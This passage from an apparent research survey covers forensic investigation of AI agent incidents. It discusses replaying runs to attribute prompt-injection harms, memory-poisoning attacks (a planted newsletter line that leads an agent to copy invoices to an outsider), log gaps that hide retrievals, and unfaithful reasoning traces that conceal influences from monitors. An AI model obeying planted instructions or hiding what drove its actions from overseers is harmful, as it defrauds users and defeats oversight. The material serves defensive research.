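Deleting a passage also shortens the context and may leave an odd gap, so the investigator may prefer to replace it with harmless text of the same form. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) has an example, written to test detectors. The attack is a note inside a bill, and the note claims to be from the user and asks for a bank transfer. The harmless version has the same opening and signature but only says that a meeting has moved. If the harm stops when the investigator replaces the attack with the harmless version, the harm depended on the request for money, not just on the presence of a strange note.

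An investigator may also need to test whether the user's request caused the harmful action. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that compares four versions of a step, pairing the original request or a masked one with the original tool result or a cleaned one. If the agent attempts the harmful action even when the request is masked, but stops when the tool result is cleaned, the tool result is the more likely cause. *AttriGuard* (2026) weakens the suspect text and blocks a tool call if the agent no longer makes it. It keeps the earlier actions unchanged so that ordinary variation in them cannot affect the comparison. Both systems run before a tool call goes through, but an investigator could make the same comparisons afterwards.

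### Finding the step where the outcome was settled

Sometimes the investigator has no suspect passage and first needs to find where the run went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to grant the refund, pays the money, and sends the customer a courteous reply. The payment caused the loss, but it only carried out the agent's earlier decision.

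Shah represents a run as a series of steps. The agent's state at step *k*, *s*(*k*), consists of the system prompt, the tool definitions and the full history. The model draws an action *a*(*k*) from those it might take in that state, and the tool returns a result *o*(*k*). At the end, a scoring rule gives the outcome a value between 0 and 1. The software can alter an action, a tool result, the history or the model itself. It can also leave all of these unchanged and have the same model choose again at step *k*, which Shah calls resampling.

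To measure a step's effect, the software keeps everything before it as recorded, resamples the step and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times and reports how far the rate of harm falls, with a confidence interval. In an invented version of the refund case, the model decides to refund in 60% of fresh attempts:

| Step resampled | Refund recurs | Fall from the recorded run |
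|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 60% | 0.40 |
| Decides to refund | 60% | 0.40 |
| Issues the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Writes the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup appears as important as the decision because every run restarted from the lookup also gives the model another chance to decide. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero. That step, here the decision to refund, is the point of commitment, after which choosing again at a later step no longer rescues the run.

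Shah tested the software on two artificial runs with known answers. In the first, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the software correctly identified it. In the second, harm occurred only if two particular steps both went wrong. Measuring each step separately assigned them too much responsibility in total, so Shah used the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over all the combinations it could join. This gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third, irrelevant step about zero. The total was 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. These tests are a good check on the arithmetic, but they don't show how the method performs on real agents.

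Resampling can miss a prompt injection that caused the refund. If the model obeys the planted instruction every time, the refund recurs in every replay, every step has an effect of zero, and the rule identifies no point of commitment. This is common enough to matter. Jia and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 91% of the variance in whether attacks succeeded was between situations, and only 9% was between reruns of the same situation. With reasoning, the share between situations fell to 62%, so resampling should reveal more about models that reason before acting. For an agent that always obeys, the investigator has to change the text. Shah's software can do that, but the tests with known answers used only resampling.

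*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a better step would have prevented the failure. The software has a language model propose three corrected versions of a step, then works out what would have followed from each. The step scores 1 if any of the three turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise. Across four sets of tasks (maths, coding, question answering and medical browsing), the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%.

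That makes it useful for debugging, but an investigator should be cautious about treating a high-scoring step as the cause. In the refund case, replacing the call that issued the refund with a refusal would prevent the loss, so that step would score 1 even though the decision came earlier. Bonagiri and colleagues couldn't execute the corrected run for every task. For the browsing tasks, a language model predicted the result instead. A manual check of 30 repairs in each of the two sets found that about 91% and 86% of those marked successful really were. The repair prompts included the correct answer for reference, and leaving it out lowered the repair rate on one set by 21 percentage points. None of the tasks involved an attack.

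### Checking that the replay matches the incident

Many explanations of agent failures come from a person or a model reading finished transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this cannot separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. In their own work on a benchmark of test attacks, responses from online services carried 84.9% of the attacks that succeeded, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks they had labelled. The first figure therefore mostly reflected how the benchmark's makers had built it, rather than agents trusting service responses too much.

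One proposal is that anyone who blames something in an agent's history for an incident should restore the system to a point partway through the run, change only the history that the agent receives, and let it continue. Investigators could correct an error, insert one, substitute harmless text of the same length, or attribute the same words to another source. They should use a method that skips this step only after validating it on cases tested this way. The proposal also calls for the investigation's report to include a replay certificate, which measures how closely the restored system matches the original when nothing has been changed.

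One of their experiments shows why the certificate is needed. They used a simulated environment in which tools failed at random and a fixed program, rather than a language model, chose the actions. At 24 points they saved a snapshot and restored it into five new processes, all with the same random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of pseudo-random choices. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

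The snapshots had left out how far the original run had advanced through its random sequence, so all five copies started from the same wrong place. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original. An investigator who compares replays only with each other could make the same mistake, so they should also compare them with the recorded incident.

Some mismatches wouldn't change a conclusion. For example, the fixed program retried failed calls and reached the same final result in every copy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test whether such mismatches alter what a language model does, and they haven't yet applied their full standard to an agent's failure. They consider Causal Agent Replay the closest existing work, but note that Shah doesn't report how often its replays match the original actions.

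### Why a rerun differs from the original

Replay can mean playing back a recording or running the model again, and only the second can test a suspected cause. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. Playing back the full recording reproduces the run without contacting the model, so removing a sentence from an email would not change the model's output. The software can also run chosen parts live and take the rest from the recording. The paper uses this to check fixes, such as an account check that would have stopped a payment to a substituted account. An investigator could test a suspected cause in the same way, by running the model live and taking the tool results from the recording.

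When the model runs live, sampling introduces chance. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using pseudo-random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that a different token can lead to a different tool call, whose result changes everything after it. An investigator who controls the machine can often reproduce the original choice by using the same model, context, settings and random state.

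A replay can produce different output even with sampling turned off. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes the common assumption that a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token, will give repeatable results. But computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference that small can change which one the model chooses.

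According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to batching in September 2025. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The reply to an investigator's request can therefore depend on how busy the service is. Engineers can write the calculations so that batch size doesn't matter, though they run somewhat slower, but a customer can't make a provider do this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made four repeated calls to a hosted model with identical requests and seeds at a temperature of 1, and none reproduced the original text, whereas all 34 calls on a system they controlled did.

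Changes in the outside world are easier to guard against, because the replay can use saved tool results. A saved result still has the attacker's text even if the web page it came from has since changed. But a replayed agent often makes new requests, which have no saved result. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, warns that a fixed list of responses is then insufficient and that the experimenter needs a rule for these requests. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled each of 50 simulated data problems three times, it reached the same decision all three times in 84% of them but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case it chose to quarantine a record every time but called the tool for alerting a human only once.

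The model may also become unavailable. A model that OpenAI has shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard interface. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 July 2026 as the last day for several dated versions, including `computer-use-preview-2025-03-11`. An investigator who opened a case about that version in August would have had to test a different model. If a provider may have changed a model without renaming it, Sardianos and colleagues say an investigator may be unable to estimate the effect at all, and should then make no claim about causation.

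| What changes | What to save | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | Seed, sampling settings and position in the random sequence | Some providers don't let customers set a seed |
| Rounding | The model's original output; on one's own servers, also the hardware, software versions, numerical precision and batch settings | Customers can't control a provider's batches |
| Instructions, documents and memory | The complete context for every model call | Little, if the copy is complete |
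| Web pages, databases and clocks | Every tool result, with its time, and a snapshot of files and databases | New requests have no recorded answer |
| The model | The exact version name and, for an open model, a copy of the weights | A closed model may be gone |

*NovaFabric* (2026), the manual for another recorder, describes rerunning a prompt a month later as "a new experiment". The rerun can still be informative. If the harm recurs in 18 of 20 unchanged replays on today's model but in only 2 of 20 without the suspect text, the text can clearly cause the harm in that model. The investigator also needs some reason to think the earlier version behaved similarly, such as unchanged replays in which the model's actions match those in the original incident. If the unchanged replays rarely produce the harm, the test provides little evidence about the original incident.

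### When either of two causes was enough

Removing one cause changes nothing if another would have produced the same harm. Philosophers and lawyers call this over-determination. In the earlier case of the finance agent, a genuine email from a manager and a planted one both asked it to pay the same supplier early. If either email was enough, the agent still pays when the investigator removes only one of them, so the investigator measures an effect of zero for each. The payment stops only when both are removed.

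Sardianos and colleagues are concerned that an attacker could arrange this deliberately by spreading an act across interchangeable agents until no single one appears to matter. They call it attribution laundering. Their answer is to compare the effect of removing all the agents together with the sum of their separate effects:

*ρ* = [effect of removing all − sum of the separate effects] ÷ effect of removing all

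Suppose two agents have both read an instruction to send a file to an outsider. Agent A sends the file. Agent B checks, finds that the file has gone and does nothing. Invented replays give these results:

| Agents removed | P(harm) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | |
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.00 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1.00 |

So *ρ* = [1.00 − (0.05 + 0)] ÷ 1.00 = 0.95. A value near 1 means the agents together produced the harm, although neither was decisive alone. If A had instead found the file and B had sent it, removing either would have prevented the harm, and *ρ* would be (1 − 2) ÷ 1 = −1.

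The score describes the group without showing what each agent did. To examine A's part, the investigator can remove A while holding B to what it actually did, which was nothing. The file then stays where it is, so A counts as a cause. This test would miss A's part if both agents had sent a copy, because B's recorded action would still deliver the file. Sardianos and colleagues would also divide responsibility with the Shapley value, which here gives A 0.525 and B 0.475. The near-even split may surprise readers who expect A to bear most of the blame for sending the file, which is one reason to report the separate and joint effects alongside the Shapley values.

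HANSARD is only a design, and nobody has calibrated *ρ* on real systems. A company that runs a spare agent in case the first one fails would get a high score even with no attacker involved. Testing every combination of ten suspect documents would mean 1,024 versions of the run, each replayed many times, so an investigator will usually have to test only a few combinations.

### Changing the model's internal state

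With a copy of the model's weights, a researcher can change the calculations inside the model without changing the text. After each layer, the model has a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to detect, for example, whether the model is treating a sentence as an instruction or as data. Patching tests whether some of the numbers affect the result by replacing them with those from another run and letting the model continue.

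Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tried both on small open models. Their probe data presented the same command either as something to carry out or as part of a note to summarise, with or without quotation marks. On the hardest test, which reversed the link between role and formatting, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.924 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only features such as length and punctuation scored about 0.51, so the probe detected more than formatting.

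They then took 100 pairs of prompts, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. From each weather prompt they copied into its partner only the part of the internal state that lay along the line separating instructions from data:

| Layer | Choices changed by that part | Choices changed by the rest of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 96% | 6% |
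| 22 | 98% | 7% |

The probe could already read the role in layers where patching had no effect on the choice of tool. A positive probe result may therefore show an investigator that the model registered a command as an instruction, without showing that this signal led to the action. In the late layers, the paired prompts were both genuine requests that needed different tools, so the test shows that tool choice is sensitive to this part of the state. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish how the model uses that state when nobody interferes.

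Their tests on simulated attacks more closely resemble a real incident. They compared runs in which the agent obeyed an injection with runs in which it resisted, and found a direction in the agent's internal state that separated the two. Reducing the state along that direction just before the agent acted cut the success rate of 96 attack runs on Qwen from 84% to 31%. Making the same edit at a random token left the rate at 83%. This is good evidence that the edited state affected whether the attacks succeeded.

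The result didn't carry over well to other sources of text. A direction learned from tool outputs cut the success of one set of tool-output attacks from 85% to 15% but barely affected attacks through Slack messages or stored memory. An investigator would need examples that match the incident. They would also need the model's weights, so only the provider could run such a test on a closed model.

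## Attacks planted in an agent's memory

Replaying a harmful session can implicate an entry in the agent's memory without showing how the entry got there. The agent may have saved the attacker's text weeks earlier, while doing harmless work for someone else. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, calls this a "long-horizon provenance failure".

### From the write to the harm

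*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) divides such an attack into three stages. The agent stores a false memory while processing a document, retrieves that memory in a later session, and acts on it. By then the document is no longer in the context window.

Suppose an accounts department shares one finance agent:

| Time | Event | Record an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 10:05 | Ana asks for a summary of a supplier's newsletter, which contains a planted line about copying invoices to an outside address | The newsletter as the agent received it, and the tool call that fetched it |
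| 2 March, 10:20 | The memory system stores "Accounts copies outgoing invoices to this address" | The entry's text, identifier and time, and the session and document it came from |
| 9 March | The system merges that entry with a genuine one about invoice formats | Both old entries and the merged one |
| 23 March, 14:00 | Ben asks the agent to send an invoice, and the software retrieves the merged entry | The identifiers and exact text of everything retrieved |
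| 23 March, 14:01 | The agent sends the invoice, with a copy to the outside address | The tool call and the mail service's log |

Ordinary logs would probably cover only the last row. Ben's session contains a memory that looks like company policy, but no hostile document. AgentLoupe, in its `AGENTS.md` case, and AgentTracer, in its cross-session test, both traced an attack across a similar gap, but each relied on a record of the write.

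An attack's chance of getting through all three stages depends heavily on the model. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that targeted an agent's actions. When a later session retrieved a false memory, the models took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests.

A planted instruction can also lead to new poisoned entries when the agent obeys it and then stores an account of what it did. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction and followed it through later sessions, up to 60 in some tests, on five memory systems. They compared copies of the memory from before and after the first write to separate the original poisoned entries from later ones. With A-MEM, a system of linked notes, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned text retrieved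 at least one later entry. An investigator who finds only a later entry could date the attack too late, and deleting only the original would leave the later entries in place.

Finding the text in memory doesn't prove that the model received it, either. Graphiti, another of the five systems, stored the instruction in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later sessions. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word but left it out of the facts it returned to the agent.

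### How untrusted text gets into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four routes:

- Outside text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as given.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the model judges that a planted claim qualifies.
- The agent condenses a long session, and the summary carries the planted text into memory.
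- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, including a step that the attacker introduced.

The entry may repeat the attacker's words on the first route, but on the other three the model decides what to write, so a search for suspicious phrases may find nothing. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that condensing can remove the wording of an injection and the sign that it came from outside, but leave the part that triggers the action. In the accounts example, an instruction in a newsletter became a statement about how the department works.

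This can happen even to an agent with no memory feature. According to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), every long session eventually needs compaction, and the summariser has to process the whole context window. With a memory system that selects what to store, software could at least check each entry.

Dash and colleagues tested the routes on OpenClaw and on HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research, with the same model in both. On average, OpenClaw stored the planted text in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Once stored, an entry influenced a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. The researchers attribute the difference partly to HERMES's looser policy on what to save and partly to its loading memory automatically at the start of each session. They say OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent calls a search tool, but Gruber and Hilgert found that it also inserts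 `MEMORY.md` automatically. This matters to an investigator because a search call appears in the transcript, while automatic loading may leave no entry.

### Logs that miss the retrieval

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, measured what each arrangement leaves in the log. In eight groups of tests, the agent was meant to get the attacker's address only by calling a memory tool. In all 289 successful attacks, the log showed a retrieval before the harmful action. Leong acknowledges that this is close to true by definition, because the agent had no other intended source for the address.

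The more informative comparison used an attack modelled on MINJA, in which an ordinary user plants records by sending the agent queries, without direct access to its memory. The agent saves its work on those queries and later reuses it as an example when a victim asks for something similar. When GPT-4.1 had to search for past examples with a tool, the log recorded it reading the poisoned record in all 80 successful attacks. When the surrounding software inserted the examples instead, the log recorded no such read in any of the 141 successful attacks. Those 141 came from only nine scenarios, so Leong calls the result directional and estimates that the true share of attacks with a logged read could be as high as about 30%.

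A log can also show memory retrievals when the attack didn't come through memory. In another of Leong's tests, the address reached the model through its context and was never in memory. The agent still looked up harmless stored facts before sending the email in 12 of the 40 successful attacks. A log of only the names and order of the calls would make these look like attacks through memory, so an investigator needs the text that each retrieval returned. Even that text can be ambiguous. In one session, the agent saved the attacker's address from its context and then recalled it, although nobody had planted it in memory.

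Leong also tested a detector that flags sessions in which an agent retrieves a memory and then sends an email. It failed because a useful assistant does the same thing, for example when it looks up a deadline and emails the team. Across 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, the detector flagged 24.7% when retrieval was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. If 100 of 10,000 sessions were attacks, then at the lower rate the detector would catch 98 of them but also flag about 2,445 harmless sessions, so fewer than 4% of its alerts would be correct.

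Even when the detector flagged only emails to outsiders, it still caught 58 of 129 legitimate emails to clients, vendors and auditors. An earlier version of the paper recommended the detector as a first filter, but the current version withdraws that advice.

Some systems log writes to memory but not reads. In 24 of the 28 successful attacks with no logged retrieval, the agent had saved something to memory before sending the email. The same pattern appeared in 22 of 33 harmless sessions, so it doesn't work as an alarm, but it is better as evidence once someone has noticed the harm. When Leong repeated the attacks and recorded what the agent saved, the agent had stored the attacker's actual text in all 37 successful attacks with a logged save. In another 53 successful attacks, neither the write nor the read went through a logged tool, and neither rule caught any of them.

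A write log with full contents can show what entered memory and when. For an agent like HERMES, which loads its stored memory at the start of a session, a complete write log would also show much of what the model received. For a system like Graphiti, which selects entries, the investigator also needs a record of which entries it selected. Leong proposes that the software log its own retrievals as separate events, which existing monitoring standards already allow.

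### Finding the entry responsible

Once a harmful action has come to light, the agent's memory may hold thousands of entries. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, rank them using two scores. The first applies the with-and-without comparison of a replay to each entry *m* that the agent retrieved:

influence(*m*) = harm in the recorded output − harm when *m* is removed

Harm is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it didn't, so an entry scores 1 for an event if removing it stops the harm. MemAudit adds up each entry's scores over all the harmful events. It replays each event only once with a given entry removed, so chance could decide an individual score.

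The second score looks for entries that conflict with others on the same subject:

anomaly(*m*) = sum over similar entries *n* of [inconsistency(*m*, *n*) × similarity(*m*, *n*)]

A small language model judges whether two entries contradict each other. MemAudit then rescales both scores and combines them, giving influence a weight of 0.6 and anomaly 0.4. With invented scores for the accounts department:

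| Entry | Influence | Anomaly | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy invoices to the outside address | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| An outdated invoice format | 0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Ben's preferred greeting | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Anomaly alone would have put the outdated format first.

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit in two MINJA settings. In the question-answering setting, planted records caused the agent to give wrong multiple-choice labels whenever a question contained the word "food". In the shopping setting, planted records steered people looking for a toothbrush to a particular product, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the purchase. The researchers removed the highest-ranked entries and ran the same tasks again. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when 20% of the memory was poisoned in the question-answering setting and 15% in the shopping setting.

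| Setting and model | Before | After random deletion | Influence only | Anomaly only | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 74% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 49% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83% | 87% | 48% | 47% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 82% | 46% | 45% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 78% | 46% | 50% | 0% |

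The paper also gives 0% for DeepSeek on questions in a separate table for the same share of poison, without explaining the difference.

These improvements are large, but they depend on the weight, which was 0.6. When GPT-4o answered questions, 34% of attacks still succeeded with a weight of 0.4, and 29% with a weight of 0.8. Tan and colleagues compared the weights on the same tasks, so 0.6 may not suit another agent's memory. They measured whether the attack stopped but did not report what share of the removed entries were poisoned. An investigator would need that figure to name one entry as the cause.

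MemAudit often fails when much of the memory is poisoned. After its clean-up, attacks on the question-answering agent still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time with a quarter of the memory poisoned, and attacks in the shopping setting succeeded 80% to 87% of the time with 24% poisoned. Removing one poisoned entry changes little if another can take its place, and poisoned entries that agree with one another no longer look anomalous.

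*MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack that uses memory entries that look plausible individually and become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together. An investigator who read the entries one at a time would miss the attack. Influence scores should be better at detecting it, because removing any necessary entry would stop the harm.

The method also assumes that someone has noticed the harm, and that the investigator can replay the event and has a record of which entries the agent retrieved. Tan and colleagues lacked that record in the shopping setting, so they ran the retrieval again, which works only if the memory hasn't changed since the incident.

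### What rewriting destroys and versions preserve

Memory systems change their contents during normal operation. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that they may summarise entries, delete older ones in favour of newer ones, or combine a new detail with an old memory. In the accounts example, if the system kept only the merged entry, it might be dated 9 March, with nothing connecting it to Ana's session. Some systems, such as Mem0, also write memories in a separate process, so a memory's write time may not match the session it came from.

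An administrator who deletes a suspect memory entry may stop the harm but also destroy the best evidence of its cause. Investigators should copy the whole memory before anyone removes anything, and run tools like MemAudit on the copy.

Versioned memory keeps earlier states. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that logs each write without overwriting earlier ones, then saves a snapshot of the entire memory with the time and a description of the change. They designed and tested it to let users undo bad updates, but an investigator could use the same records. Restoring the snapshot in force at 14:00 on 23 March would allow a fair rerun of the retrieval for Ben's request. Earlier snapshots would show the merge on 9 March and the first appearance of the outside address on 2 March.

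The snapshots would not identify the newsletter. ChronoMem's description of a change can include the session, so the investigator could find Ana's transcript but would still have to search it for the source. Dash and colleagues propose recording each entry's origin when the agent writes the entry, which would link it directly to the newsletter.

Google's Vertex AI offers a narrower form of versioning that keeps a separate revision history for each memory. An investigator could use one of these histories to see how a single memory changed. To reconstruct everything the agent could have retrieved at a given time, however, they would have to combine the histories of every memory, including any deleted since then.

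Restoring an old version repairs the memory, but Ben's invoice has already been sent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that most of them could not identify which decisions a bad entry had affected. If the accounts department had logged every retrieval, an investigator could list each session that received the planted entry and check whether other invoices had gone to the same address.

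## Explanations written by models as evidence

An agent that sends an invoice to a stranger may also explain why, in its reasoning trace, in a note beside the tool call, or in a later answer to an investigator. Gruber and Hilgert describe reasoning traces as evidence with no counterpart in traditional software. An investigator may also give the logs to a second model and ask it what happened. Either model can produce a fluent account that the records do not support.

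### What providers disclose

How much of an agent's reasoning an investigator can read depends on the model the agent uses. For *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) received full traces from Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, Grok 3 Mini and gpt-oss-120b, but only summaries from three Claude 4.5 models. Claude and Gemini return encrypted data with their summaries, which is worth preserving because the provider may be able to decrypt it.

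*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two main reasons why developers withhold the full text of a model's reasoning. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman want developers to give full access to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. There is some precedent for this in a pilot risk assessment, where developers shared the raw reasoning of internal models with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A company investigating a fraudulent payment is not among the paper's examples, so it would probably have to work with a summary.

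Even the full text of a model's reasoning can be hard to follow. In a report on misbehaviour by its own agents, OpenAI printed excerpts of their reasoning beside "plain-language interpretations". Writing such an interpretation involves judgement, so an investigator who uses one should keep the original text with it.

### Whether a trace mentions what changed the answer

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may reach an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need to produce the text to reach the answer, even though the words do not describe the calculation. Or it may hide information in its choice or order of words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of this last behavior in the model GPT-6 Astra.

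The usual test is to introduce something that changes the model's answer and check whether the trace mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used this test with six kinds of hint added to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting such hints, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

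Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and more explicit hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and a third to unauthorised access to the answer key. Models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 runs, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint, at 79.4% for unauthorised access, 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for the earlier conversation.

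DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost double its result in the earlier one. Young suggests that the clearer hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. An investigator therefore cannot apply a model's published rate to an incident.

The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on how researchers count. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which accepted certain key phrases as sufficient, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the first method gave 53.9% and the second 97.3%, because the reasoning often mentioned the professor without clearly relying on the professor's opinion. An investigator who searches a trace for the attacker's words can likewise find them in reasoning that doesn't clearly rely on them.

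The final answer that the user receives is usually a poor substitute for the trace. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Direct instructions and passing details

A prompt injection tells the model to do something, while the hints in these tests mostly suggest an answer. Duzan and Cooper Stickland compared the two kinds of influence by presenting the same detail in different ways. In one task, the model helped a user choose between two flights. The prompt either mentioned in passing that people had criticised one airline's labour practices, or told the model to act on this fact and conceal that it had done so.

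Another model, based on GPT-5, then read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had played a part. On a sample of 120 cases, it agreed with human readers 88.3% of the time. The table shows how often it detected an influence that had changed the outcome, across seven models.

| Task | Direct instruction | Passing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 62% | 16% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% |
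| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 75% for Grok 3 Mini, 5% on average for the other six |
| Choice of a software library | 94% | 93% |

For the multiple-choice questions, the "passing detail" was a pattern in the worked examples, whose correct answers were all in the same position.

These results are fairly encouraging for tracing injections, because models often revealed an instruction in their reasoning even when told to hide it. But the instructions came from the user or the system prompt, not from a document an agent had fetched, so the experiment does not measure how often models would reveal an indirect injection. The judge also knew which detail to look for, which an investigator may not.

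Attackers do not always need an instruction. The poisoned memory in the accounts department was a statement that the department copies its invoices to a certain address. That is closer to a passing detail than to an instruction, and the model might act on it without mentioning it. But the model might mention it because it is relevant to the task, unlike most of the details that Duzan and Cooper Stickland used.

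Newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was generally less informative to a monitoring model than the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer, but it remained in a few tests. In one set of health questions, OpenAI changed the prompt in a way that shifted Astra's answers, while Astra's reasoning gave an "independent-looking rationale".

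On the same questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than its predecessor's did. This is the opposite of the pattern Young found, so an investigator should read both the trace and the answer.

### How much weight a trace deserves

Traces can be useful even when incomplete. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can help reveal bad behaviour even if it does not exactly match the model's internal computation. OpenAI's results support this, since monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. AgentTracer's lower accuracy without reasoning-based links also supports it.

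However, these results show only that traces help on average, and the reason given in a particular trace may not be the true one. When OpenAI used a model to read Astra's reasoning and judge whether awareness of oversight had affected Astra's behaviour, it similarly described that judgement as "necessarily not causal".

The finance agent received the same payment request in a manager's email and a planted one. If its trace mentions only the manager's email, the investigator has a reason to examine that email first but cannot rule out the planted one. If the trace quotes the planted email and states an intention to follow it, that is better evidence that the planted email influenced the agent. A replay could test whether the manager's email was enough on its own.

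An investigator can learn little from a trace that mentions neither email, especially if it is short or a summary. The model may have ignored both emails, or the provider's summary may have left out the relevant sentence.

Questioning the agent after the incident is less reliable, because the model generates its answer as new text in a new context. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted a hint into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the model then left Einstein off a list. When they asked it to explain the list, its new trace included the sentence "I can't reveal that irrational bias." In its reply to the user, the model didn't mention the bias and attributed its choices to a focus on the 20th century. An investigator should therefore give more weight to a trace saved during the incident than to an explanation the agent gives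 later.

### When a second model reads the logs

A long agent session can produce more records than a person has time to read. A language model can read them, but the records may not contain the connections needed to answer some questions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* gives the example of whether an email's recipient came from a web page or from the user.

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI readers recognise such gaps. They used saved runs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks and attacks. In these runs, agents based on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash worked for customers of an imaginary bank. Before each tool call, the researchers asked the agent to describe its action, add a note and list, in a field called Basis, the identifiers of the inputs it was using.

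The researchers considered 96 runs, half with a planted instruction and half without, and chose them without regard to whether an attack had succeeded. In 64 runs, they could select an action and a value to trace, such as the account number in a payment. For each one, they asked three questions:

1. Does the value appear in the user's genuine request?
2. Which earlier records from outside, such as documents and tool results, contain it?
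3. Which of those records did the agent cite in its Basis field?

In case rcase-001, the agent opened a bill containing the account number UK12345678901234567890. The log stored the bill's text as the result of the first action, `act-01.result`. In its second action, the agent sent money to that account and listed `in-3` as the basis for the payment.

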